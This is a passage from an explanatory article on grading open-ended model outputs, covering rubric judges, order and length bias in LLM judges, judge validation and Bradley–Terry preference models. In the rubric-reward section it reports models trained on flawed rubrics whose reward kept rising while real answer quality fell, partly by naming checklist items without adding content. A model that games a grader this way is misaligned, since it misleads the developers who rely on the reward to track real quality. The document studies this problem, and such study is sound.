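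Xie and colleagues had tried two simpler methods. In the first, the judge saw no reference and marked each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. About half of the scores were close to 1, which made good and poor reports hard to tell apart. The lack of a reference may not be the only reason, because the final method has a finer scale as well as a reference. In the second, the judge decided whether a report by the model in training won, tied or lost against one by a stronger model. The model in training lost nearly every time, so almost all the scores were zero.

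The quality of the comparison answer matters in evaluation too. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by having a judge compare each one's answers with those of a fixed model. The rankings were least reliable when the fixed model was one of the best or one of the worst. If nearly every model loses to the comparison answer, the verdicts can't be used to rank them.

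### Who writes the rubric

In *QUEST*, the rubric determines what a report should contain, instead of the reference. People write some rubrics, and language models write many others. *RARE* (2026) describes several methods for generating them. A model can turn the user's instructions into a checklist, or compare a preferred answer with a rejected one and list what makes the first better. Some methods then remove criteria that would rank the rejected answer above the preferred one.

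A rubric based on one good answer can turn that answer's incidental features into requirements. If someone made each fact in writer D's summary of the factory closure a criterion, other good summaries would lose points for leaving out some of those facts, just as they do when facts are counted against that single reference. Such a rubric would resemble an overspecified software test. Style can become a requirement too, if a good story happens to open with dialogue and the rubric then includes that as a criterion.

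Comparing two answers doesn't remove the problem, because the preferred answer may differ from the rejected one in ways that didn't affect the preference. A more general criterion, such as "explains why the closure matters", would accept answers about the lost jobs, the debts or the effect on the town, but it would also leave more to the judge's taste.

### Repairing a rubric

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, identify other faults. A rubric can leave out something important, reward the same quality several times through overlapping criteria, or contain a criterion that favors worse answers. They propose a repair called Recursive Rubric Decomposition:

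1. A language model drafts criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample answers.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. The method discards criteria that largely repeat others. It also discards those that prefer answers by a weak model, Llama3-8B, to answers by a stronger one, GPT-4o.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the method has rejected 15 proposed criteria.
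5. The final weights reduce the influence of criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together.

The last step follows from a bound on the judge's chance of choosing the worse of two answers. In simplified form, it is:

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−½ × (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w contains the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favor the better answer, and Σ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. The larger the fraction, the lower the bound on the error. Adding a second, equally useful criterion doubles the fraction if its errors are independent of the first one's, but leaves it unchanged if the two always make the same errors.

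The researchers tested the rubrics on two benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, while PPE contains 10,200 choices by chatbot users. The table shows how often each of two judges picked the right answer, in percent.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
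| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Repaired, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Repaired, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

A rubric written from the prompt alone did more harm than good. On JudgeBench, it made both judges, GPT-4o and Llama, less accurate than random guessing. The repaired rubrics did best throughout. With equal weights, they kept most of their advantage over no rubric when GPT-4o was the judge, but only about a third to a half of it with Llama. On PPE, which is more relevant to open-ended work, the gains over no rubric were smaller, at 6.6 and 4.0 percentage points.

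However, the repair could make a rubric less fair to unusual good answers. Step 2 treats a criterion as too broad if three of the eight sample answers meet it. If all eight are good in different ways, the narrower criteria may only describe what one or two of them do. The filter in step 3 would remove such a criterion only if it repeated another or favored the weak model. Picking the better of two answers doesn't test for this problem, because the benchmark assumes that one is better.

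### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers increasingly use rubric scores as rewards for tasks whose answers can't be checked exactly. When Shen and colleagues trained two small models with their repaired rubrics, the reward rose by up to 160% for one and 60% for the other, compared with roughly 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. A rising reward doesn't guarantee better answers, but the trained models also improved on two separate benchmarks, one of them about health.

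Mahmoud and colleagues examined what a model learns when its judge or rubric is flawed. They trained a model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the reward based on the stronger models' verdicts leveled off. In medicine, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria (by weight) that the judge newly credited early in training, and 65% later. A common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With a better judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

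A stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judges without a rubric have biases too, but a bias toward longer answers would probably have helped the trained model.

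The effect of training on rubric rewards depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), it lowered a measure of how appropriate the answers were by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. One difference is that the medical rubrics rewarded merely naming a checklist item 32% as much as adding real content that nobody had requested, while the writing rubrics gave no detectable reward for naming items. The researchers still don't know why writing improved.

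#### Do rubric rewards preserve variety?

In principle, grading with a rubric doesn't have to reduce variety. If four metaphors about time meet every criterion, they all get the same score, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and doesn't train the model to produce any of them less often.

A model learns nothing from criteria that all its answers meet, so *RARE* replaces them during training with new ones that only some answers meet. This helps while some answers are actually worse than others. Once all of them are good, a new criterion can separate them only by taste, and training will then favor one kind of good answer.

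Little direct evidence shows which effect is stronger. *Open Rubric System* (2026) tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy usually falls steadily when developers train a model on a preference model's scores. With rubric rewards, it fell at first, then rose and settled at a higher level. But higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more varied ideas, since a model can tell the same story in different words.

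In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured variety across whole answers. Their method finds the criteria that a model often fails and temporarily adds up to five of them to the prompt. It keeps the answers that score above the model's usual average, trains the model to produce similar ones without the added criteria, and later returns to ordinary rubric training. When six answers to the same creative-writing prompt were scored as a set, the trained model scored 5.8% higher than the original 4-billion-parameter model.

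This shows that rubric training needn't reduce variety, at least with the added hints. The hints also improved quality, since ordinary rubric training lowered the small model's scores for coherence and style, while Hou and colleagues' method raised every quality score. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with their method scored 6.0 points higher than both the original model and one trained on rubric rewards alone.

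## LLM judges that see no reference

Developers who have neither a reference answer nor a rubric can show an LLM judge only the prompt and the output. When two answers are equally good, the judge's verdict may depend on their order, their length or how familiar their style is.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

A *pointwise* judge grades one answer at a time, for example on a scale of 1 to 5. A *pairwise* judge compares two answers to the same prompt. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists win, tie and lose as the common options for a pairwise judge, but some developers leave out the tie to force a choice.

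Pointwise judges often give two answers the same score on a five-point scale. A tie may mean that the answers are equally good or only that the scale is too coarse to separate them.

Some pairwise designs allow ties on individual criteria but not in the final verdict. In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge lists the differences between two answers and labels each as material or immaterial. It turns the material ones into criteria, chooses either answer or a tie on each, and then must pick an overall winner. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless requested in the prompt, which removes some bad reasons for a verdict. But if two good stories have no material differences, the judge must still pick one without a good reason.

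Developers usually summarize pairwise verdicts as a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A common convention counts each tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / all comparisons

Judges often favor the answer shown in one position, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. Suppose a judge compares models A and B both ways on 100 prompts. It picks A's answer in both orders on 30 prompts and B's on 20. On the other 50, it picks whichever answer comes first. Counting each of those 50 ties as half a win gives A a win rate of (30 + 25)/100, or 55%, while leaving them out gives 30/50, or 60%. If the judge had seen only one order, A would have won 80% of the time if always shown first and 30% if always shown second.

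With more than two models, leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena fit a statistical model to the comparisons and use it to estimate win rates. However the win rate is calculated, a value near 50% can mean that two models are equally good on every prompt or that each is clearly better on half of them.

### The order of the answers

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which one is better, so a judge that changes its verdict after the swap must be wrong at least once. Testing for this order bias requires no human ratings, which makes it the easiest bias to measure.

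In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models summarized 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, with the article placed before or after them. The judges could not declare a tie. The table shows the percentage of the 1,200 pairs for which each judge picked the same position both times.

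| Judge | Article before: first position twice | Article before: second position twice | Article after: first position twice | Article after: second position twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

The order of the summaries decided between 24% and 53% of the comparisons. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favored the summary placed next to the article, so the direction of the bias depended largely on the prompt's layout.

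Other studies also suggest that a judge has no fixed favorite position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used SummEval summaries, the same model's verdict changed with the order on 329 pairs, and on 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second position more strongly, choosing whichever summary came second on 794 of 908 such pairs and whichever came first on only one.

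Larger models tend to be less biased by the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Of three newer models with built-in reasoning (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2), only Gemini stayed below 5 points.

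The first-position share can hide a lot of inconsistency, however, because errors in opposite directions cancel. When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b picked whichever summary came first in both orderings on 11.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 12.3%. Its first-position share was therefore 49.5%, close to the ideal 50%, even though order decided nearly a quarter of the comparisons.

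Order matters most when the answers are close in quality, according to research cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge relies on position when it can't find a difference in quality. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured how alike the summaries were in wording and meaning and had no human ratings of quality. The pairs on which judges flipped had an average embedding similarity of 0.876, barely higher than the 0.868 for the other pairs, but two summaries can be equally good without being alike.

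#### Letting the judge declare a tie

Adding an "equal" option on its own often made the verdicts less consistent. When the judges gave one overall verdict per pair, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations. Some judges called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, even though it almost never used the option.

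The tie option worked better when the judges compared the summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and wrote an analysis before each verdict. The analysis and the tie option reduced disagreement by 44–65%, compared with judging each criterion without either. With both, the judges called 51–67% of the comparisons equal in both orders and named the same winner in both orders on only 9–29%. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether so many ties were correct or the judges were too cautious.

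The remaining disagreement was greatest on informativeness, with a median of 42.7%, compared with 4.0% on fluency. Informativeness depends on which facts a summary includes, and good summaries differ most in which facts they include.

### Length and familiar style

Length bias is harder to measure than order bias because a longer answer may really be better. *Reliability without Validity* measures it by the correlation between verdict and difference in length, which also reflects any real advantage of longer answers. A better method is to compare answers of nearly equal length and see how much the verdicts change.

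Zarei and colleagues made the summaries similar in length by having a program count the words in each one and return it to the model for revision until it was close to 10% of the article's length. Before this step, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner, and the average gap between winner and loser was 13 to 14 words. Afterward, the gap was about one word, and the longer summary won 57%. Part of the original advantage may have come from the extra facts in the longer summaries rather than from bias toward length.

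*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research finding that LLM judges prefer longer answers more strongly than people do, and evidence that judges favor their own outputs. Researchers can measure this self-preference by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people or other judges on the same pairs. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers isn't enough, since those answers may be the best ones. In Zarei and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120b wrote and judged summaries, and overall it did not favor its own more than the other three judges did. If all four judges liked the same machine-written style, though, this comparison would not reveal it.

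### Why a small bias decides between equal answers

Suppose a judge prefers longer answers slightly. Let Δq be the true difference in quality between a longer and a shorter answer, b the judge's constant bonus for length, and σ the standard deviation of its random errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the judge picks the longer answer is:

P(longer wins) = Φ((Δq + b) / σ)

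A judge's bias toward longer answers matters more when the two answers are similar in quality. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points to the longer answer's score on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two scores has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the longer answer is better by a full point, the bonus raises its chance of winning from 97.7% to 98.6%. If the answers are equally good, the bonus raises that chance from 50% to 57.9%.

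Testing on more prompts does not remove a judge's bias toward longer answers. Over 1,000 prompts, the biased judge would pick the model with longer answers about 579 times, even if the two models were equally good. An unbiased judge would pick it between 469 and 531 times in 95% of such tests, so 579 wins would look like strong evidence that the model is better. Reducing the judge's random errors makes the problem worse. If they shrink to 0.05 points, the longer answer wins 97.7% of the time although it is no better.

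Order bias is easier to correct than length or style bias. If each model's answers appear in the favored position half of the time, the advantage cancels out of the win rate. Swapping the order doesn't change an answer's length or style, so a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass every order-swapping test.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues compared automatic graders with people on open-ended requests, and measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, comes from real conversations with a chatbot. They used GPT-4o to select 26,070 open-ended queries from 37,426 short English ones. Of the open-ended queries, 58.0% were requests for creative content and 15.2% were for brainstorming or ideas.

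#### Similarity within and between models

The researchers tested more than 70 models, and give detailed results for 25. They had each model answer 100 open-ended queries 50 times each. They then converted the answers to embeddings and computed the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same query. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When they used a sampling method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2.0, 61.2% of the answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

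Different models' answers to the same query were nearly as similar, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. The 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight different models on average. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to different queries had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same query share a topic and usually a format, so they would be more similar even if their ideas differed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same query with different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7. An average near 0.8 therefore isn't enough to show that the models' answers repeat the same ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues call the case for a dangerous "hivemind" inconclusive.

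The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't show that models' answers are varied either. It uses newer models, so it isn't a direct replication, and most of these models' metaphors about time still included a river. Rewording the prompts raised the measured variety, but the researchers don't know whether the answers stayed as good.

#### Comparing graders with 25 people

For the comparison with human ratings, Jiang and colleagues picked 50 of the queries. They sorted the models' answers to each query into 15 clusters and drew one answer from each cluster, so that the answers would differ. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5. People also compared 500 pairs of answers, with 25 judgments per pair, and could choose a strong preference, a slight preference or similar quality. In total, the study collected 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

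People often disagreed. On some pairs, their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

The researchers then scored the same answers in three ways, including with six preference models, which the next section explains, and four LLM judges. The judges were two models, GPT-4o and the smaller Prometheus, each with one set of instructions for rating overall quality and another for rating helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

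They also used 56 language models, but didn't ask these for a verdict. They computed each answer's *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. For an answer with N tokens x_1 … x_N, it is:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}))

Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, which the study treated as a sign of quality. Across all 750 answers, the average rank correlation with the mean human rating was 0.361 for predictability, 0.330 for the preference models and 0.305 for the judges. The best judge, GPT-4o rating overall quality, reached 0.434.

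Predictability thus matched people's ratings slightly better than the average judge did. A judge that merely gave predictable text higher scores would look fairly competent in this comparison. It could also score the river metaphor above an equally good glacier metaphor, because models usually write the river one. The study doesn't show whether its judges had this bias. Testing for it would require answers that people rate equally but that differ in perplexity.

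#### Does the correlation fall because the graders fail?

Jiang and colleagues found that the correlations were lower among answers of similar quality. They concluded that the graders are poorly calibrated to people's ratings of such answers, and worry that training will then favor one good answer over others that people like as much.

But a correlation falls whenever the range of quality narrows, even if the judge makes exactly the same errors. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error. With standard deviations σ_Q for quality and σ_E for the error, the correlation between score and quality is:

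r = σ_Q / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

If both standard deviations are 1, the correlation is 0.71. If the quality of the answers varies half as much, it is 0.45. If the answers are all equally good, the human averages differ only because of noise, so no judge can correlate with them except by chance.

This effect, called *range restriction*, may explain much of the study's result. To get answers of similar quality, the researchers removed those with unusually high or low average ratings. Their strictest version kept 598 of the 750 answers. If the average ratings follow a bell curve, dropping the most extreme 20% reduces their standard deviation to about 66% of its original size. The standard formula for the new correlation is:

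r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the original correlation and u is the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one, which is 0.66. The table compares the study's results with this estimate. The estimate is rough because it assumes a shape for the distribution and uses a formula meant for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

| Grader | All 750 answers | 598 answers without extreme ratings | Expected from range restriction alone |
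|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge, overall quality | 0.434 | 0.277 | 0.30 |
| Tulu 3 8B preference model | 0.462 | 0.351 | 0.33 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B v0.2 preference model | 0.386 | 0.239 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | 0.364 | 0.266 | 0.25 |

The observed correlations are close to the estimates, some above and some below. So most of the drop would have occurred even if the graders were no worse at judging similar answers.

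The paper's additional analyses support the same conclusion. The researchers also selected the 40% of answers with the most similar ratings, either across all queries or within each query. They tried several selection methods, so the table gives ranges.

| Grader | All answers | Most similar 40%, all queries together | Most similar 40%, within each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.361 | 0.149–0.265 | 0.341–0.428 |
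| Preference models | 0.330 | 0.096–0.164 | 0.278–0.332 |
| LLM judges | 0.305 | 0.091–0.121 | 0.206–0.244 |

Selecting from all the queries together narrows the whole range of ratings, and every correlation drops sharply. Selecting within each query keeps the differences between queries, and the correlations then fall somewhat for the judges but hardly at all for perplexity and the preference models.

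The within-query figures don't rule out length bias in the graders. They seem to pool answers from all 50 queries, so a grader could do well by predicting which queries get higher-rated answers, yet still rank equally good answers to the same query by length.

#### Answers that divide people

The correlations also fell on answers that people disagreed about, though the result depended on how the researchers measured disagreement. Among the 30 answers with the most evenly spread ratings, the correlations were −0.108 for perplexity, −0.073 for the preference models and 0.070 for the judges. Among the 30 with the most votes outside the most popular rating, the preference models' correlation was 0.378, higher than on the full set. With only 30 answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.36.

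Range restriction probably contributes too. An answer can't average close to 1 or 5 if the raters are deeply divided, so the most disputed answers average nearer the middle. Those averages are also less precise. If half of the raters give a 1 and half give a 5, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.4, compared with 0.1 when half give a 3 and half a 4.

A mean rating may also be the wrong target for such answers. A joke that half of readers love and half dislike gets the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre.

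The study does show that people disagree widely about open-ended answers and that these graders followed the average human rating only loosely, even on the full set. GPT-4o and Prometheus are old, so newer judges may do better. Correlations can't show whether a grader unfairly favors some good answers, because they don't measure how much its scores differ between equally good answers. A direct test would take answers to the same query that people rate equally, measure the gaps between the grader's scores, and check whether the same kind of answer keeps scoring higher.

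### Validating a judge when several ratings are right

Before relying on a judge, developers usually compare its ratings with people's. Checking that the judge scores the same text consistently isn't enough. In *AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026), an LLM judge scored 480 social-media texts three times each, and its scores were fairly consistent. The scores suggested, for example, that giving the writing model a brand profile made its texts more consistent with the brand by 0.16 points out of 5, though this gain wasn't statistically significant. Human reviewers did not consistently see the same effects, but they also agreed little with one another, so it is unclear whether the judge or the reviewers were right.

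The standard way to validate a judge hides such disagreement. Developers collect several human ratings per item, combine them into one "gold" rating, often by majority vote, and count how often the judge agrees with it. Guerdan and colleagues point out that this fails when more than one rating is reasonable. A rater limited to "yes" or "no" has to pick one even if both seem defensible, and people and LLM judges may make this choice differently.

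They compare this *forced choice* with *response sets*, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. For one item, they describe the relation between the two as:

O = F(Eθ)

θ contains the share of raters who would accept each possible set of options after careful thought. E accounts for mistakes, and F gives the probability that a rater who accepts a certain set picks each option in it. O is the resulting distribution of forced choices, and it is all that a normal validation study records.

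Suppose raters must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a metaphor is original, and none of them makes mistakes. On reflection, 10% would accept only "yes", 30% only "no", and 60% either answer. Raters who accept both pick "no" 80% of the time, perhaps out of caution. Then 10% + 20% × 60%, or 22%, say "yes". Judge P accepts the same answers in the same proportions as the raters, but picks "yes" 80% of the time when it accepts both. Judge Q never accepts both, and picks "yes" in 22% of its runs.

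| | Says "yes" when forced to choose | Accepts "yes" when allowed to mark both |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 22% | 70% |
| Judge P | 58% | 70% |
| Judge Q | 22% | 22% |

A forced-choice study would select Judge Q, which matches people exactly, and reject Judge P, whose majority verdict is the opposite of theirs. With response sets, Judge P matches people and Judge Q is far off. The choice of judge would also matter to a developer who wanted to keep every metaphor that at least half of the raters could call original, because Judge Q would wrongly reject this one.

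In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues tested the problem on ratings of toxic online comments, with five commercial models as judges. The judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings, though the largest loss in the paper's final version was 31%. The argument applies to any rating on which reasonable people can accept more than one answer, although this test covered toxicity and not the quality of, say, a story.

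Existing validation data rarely contain response sets. To convert forced choices into response sets, developers need to know how raters choose when they accept several options. They could estimate this by asking some raters for both a forced choice and a response set. For a yes-or-no question, they can also add a "maybe" option and instruct raters always to use it when both answers are reasonable. The forced choice then contains the same information as the response set.

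For pairs of answers, a tie option can serve a similar purpose if people and judges follow the same rule for declaring ties. They may not by default. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the share of "equal" verdicts ranged from 0% to 26% across judges that saw the same summaries.

A judge that passes validation on one task may still fail on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. Developers who want to grade stories therefore need human ratings of stories, including pairs that people consider equally good.

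## Preference models trained on people's choices

A preference model is trained on choices made by someone, who may be another model, after reading a prompt and two answers and picking the better one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on two datasets, one of which consists of 270,000 choices by GPT-4o. In the Artificial Hivemind study, preference models followed people's average ratings only loosely, and one possible reason is that choices leave out some information.

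### The Bradley–Terry model

Most preference models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted chance that a person will prefer one to the other. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance with a gap of 1 and a 95% chance with a gap of 3. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

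The preference model itself is usually a language model altered to output one number instead of a next word. For each pair in the dataset, its loss is:

loss = ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the rejected answer scores 2 points above the chosen one, the loss is 2.13, and if it scores 2 points below, the loss is 0.13. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose 25 people compare two metaphors about time, and 15 choose the river over the glacier. If P is the predicted chance of choosing the river, the average loss is −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P), which is lowest when P = 0.6. The fitted gap between the two metaphors' scores is therefore ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A real preference model fits many pairs with the same parameters and won't match any one of them exactly, but it averages over similar pairs in the same way.

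At least three situations could produce this 15-to-10 vote:

- All 25 people slightly prefer the river, and each would pick it 60% of the time.
- Fifteen people strongly prefer the river, and ten strongly prefer the glacier.
- Five people prefer the river, and the other 20 like both equally and pick at random, ten each way.

The fitted gap is 0.41 in all three cases, but it describes individual people's opinions only in the first. In the second, each metaphor is the better answer for some people, and in the third the two are nearly equal. The model can't distinguish these cases because its training data contain only the choices, without how strong each preference was or who made each choice.

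### What happens to ties

The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, so anyone who collects data for it must decide how to handle people who see no difference. Suppose 7 of the 25 people prefer the river, 2 prefer the glacier, and 16 have no preference.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) point out in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that conventional datasets force a choice. In one well-known dataset, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. Across ten preference models trained on that dataset, the average gap between the two answers was 0.0027. If the 16 undecided people in the metaphor example split evenly when forced to choose, the vote becomes 15 to 10 and the gap becomes 0.41. Counting each tie as half a win, as is often done in win rates,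 gives the same result.

Dropping the ties instead leaves a vote of 7 to 2 and a gap of ln(7/2), or 1.25. The model then predicts that 78% of people prefer the river, although 64% had no preference.

Developers also drop close pairs after collecting the data. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys methods that select pairs with a clear margin between the better and the worse answer, though other methods deliberately look for uncertain pairs. For their RIGHTDIFF judge, Chen and colleagues had a language model label about 109,000 pairs again and kept only those where its label matched the original. Such a filter removes mislabeled pairs, but probably also many pairs of equally good answers, because a second label on those is close to random.

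Forcing a choice does limited harm if undecided people choose at random, because two equally good answers still get equal scores given enough data. But if 60% of undecided people pick the more familiar-sounding answer (a tendency called typicality bias), the scores of two equally good answers differ by 0.41, however many choices the developer collects.

### Pooling people who disagree

When raters want different things, a preference model combines their choices into one ranking by a rule that nobody explicitly chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this rule is the *Borda count*, a voting method that ranks options by their average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

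The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose 25 raters compare three metaphors. Fifteen rank the river first, the glacier second and the pickpocket third. The other ten rank the glacier first, the pickpocket second and the river third. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the glacier wins with 35 points to the river's 30, even though most raters prefer the river.

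| Metaphor | Wins against river | Wins against glacier | Wins against pickpocket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Glacier | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Pickpocket | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fifteen people rank the river first, so it beats each of the other metaphors 15 to 10. But the glacier has a higher average win rate, because everyone prefers it to the pickpocket. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores the glacier 0.31 points above the river and predicts that 58% of people prefer the glacier, when only 40% do. Without the pickpocket, the river would be 0.41 points ahead. The ranking of two good answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

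The glacier may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 15 who like the river best falsely ranked the glacier below the pickpocket, the river would win.

A choice shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so a minority's strong preferences get little weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. Information about a grant for low-income students is a small nuisance to most users and very valuable to a few. If 80% choose answers without it, the preference model scores answers that include it 1.39 points lower, even if their average benefit is larger. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from choices alone. But if disagreement affects all answers in the same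 random way, the ranking learned from pooled choices generally matches the ranking by average benefit.

### Testing whether equal answers get equal scores

Most tests of preference models assume that one answer is better, so they treat a tie as a defect or ignore it. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for grading research ideas, treats fewer ties as better. Its preference models gave both ideas the same score in at most 1.14% of pairs, while LLM judges limited to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40–60%. *IsoVRBench* (2026) notes that published benchmarks usually leave ties out when calculating accuracy. One video-grading model in that study ranked second when ties were left out and seventh when they counted as errors.

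The Ties part of RewardBench 2 tests the opposite ability. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A preference model scores many right and wrong answers to each prompt and should give all the right ones similar scores, well above the wrong ones. The test has two conditions:

- *Accuracy*: the lowest-scoring right answer scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one.
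- *Margin*: the gap between those two answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, give the formula:

Ties score = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × margin

Suppose a model scores the correct answers red 5.0, green 4.6 and indigo 3.8, and the wrong answer brown 3.0. It meets the accuracy condition because indigo, the lowest-scoring correct answer, still scores above brown. It fails the margin condition because indigo is only 0.8 above brown, while red is 1.2 above indigo. The model therefore gets 0.6 for this prompt. If indigo had scored 4.5, the model would have gotten 1.

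The table shows some of the results Malik and colleagues published in June 2025. The average covers all six parts of the benchmark, five of which have a single right answer per prompt.

| Grader | Type | Average | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | LLM judge | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained by Malik and colleagues | Preference model | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 83.7 |
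| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Preference model | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 4B) | Preference model | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The grader with the best average, Skywork V2 on Llama, was nine points behind the leader on Ties. A developer who picks a grader by its overall score may miss one that treats equally good answers more fairly. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out because it doesn't fit the study's set-up.

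The training data made a large difference. Malik and colleagues' preference models based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on Ties when trained on the GPT-4o choices, 56.0 when trained on another dataset, and 87.6 when trained on both. All used the Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine how a model scores equally good answers.

#### How unequal the scores are

A preference model can get a respectable Ties score even if it gives correct answers very different scores. Viswanathan and colleagues tested four widely used preference models and reported the two conditions separately. They also measured how often the scores of two equally good answers differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. All figures are percentages.

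| Preference model | Accuracy | Margin | Ties score | Equal answers scored alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.0 | 52.0 | 80.2 | 42.4 |
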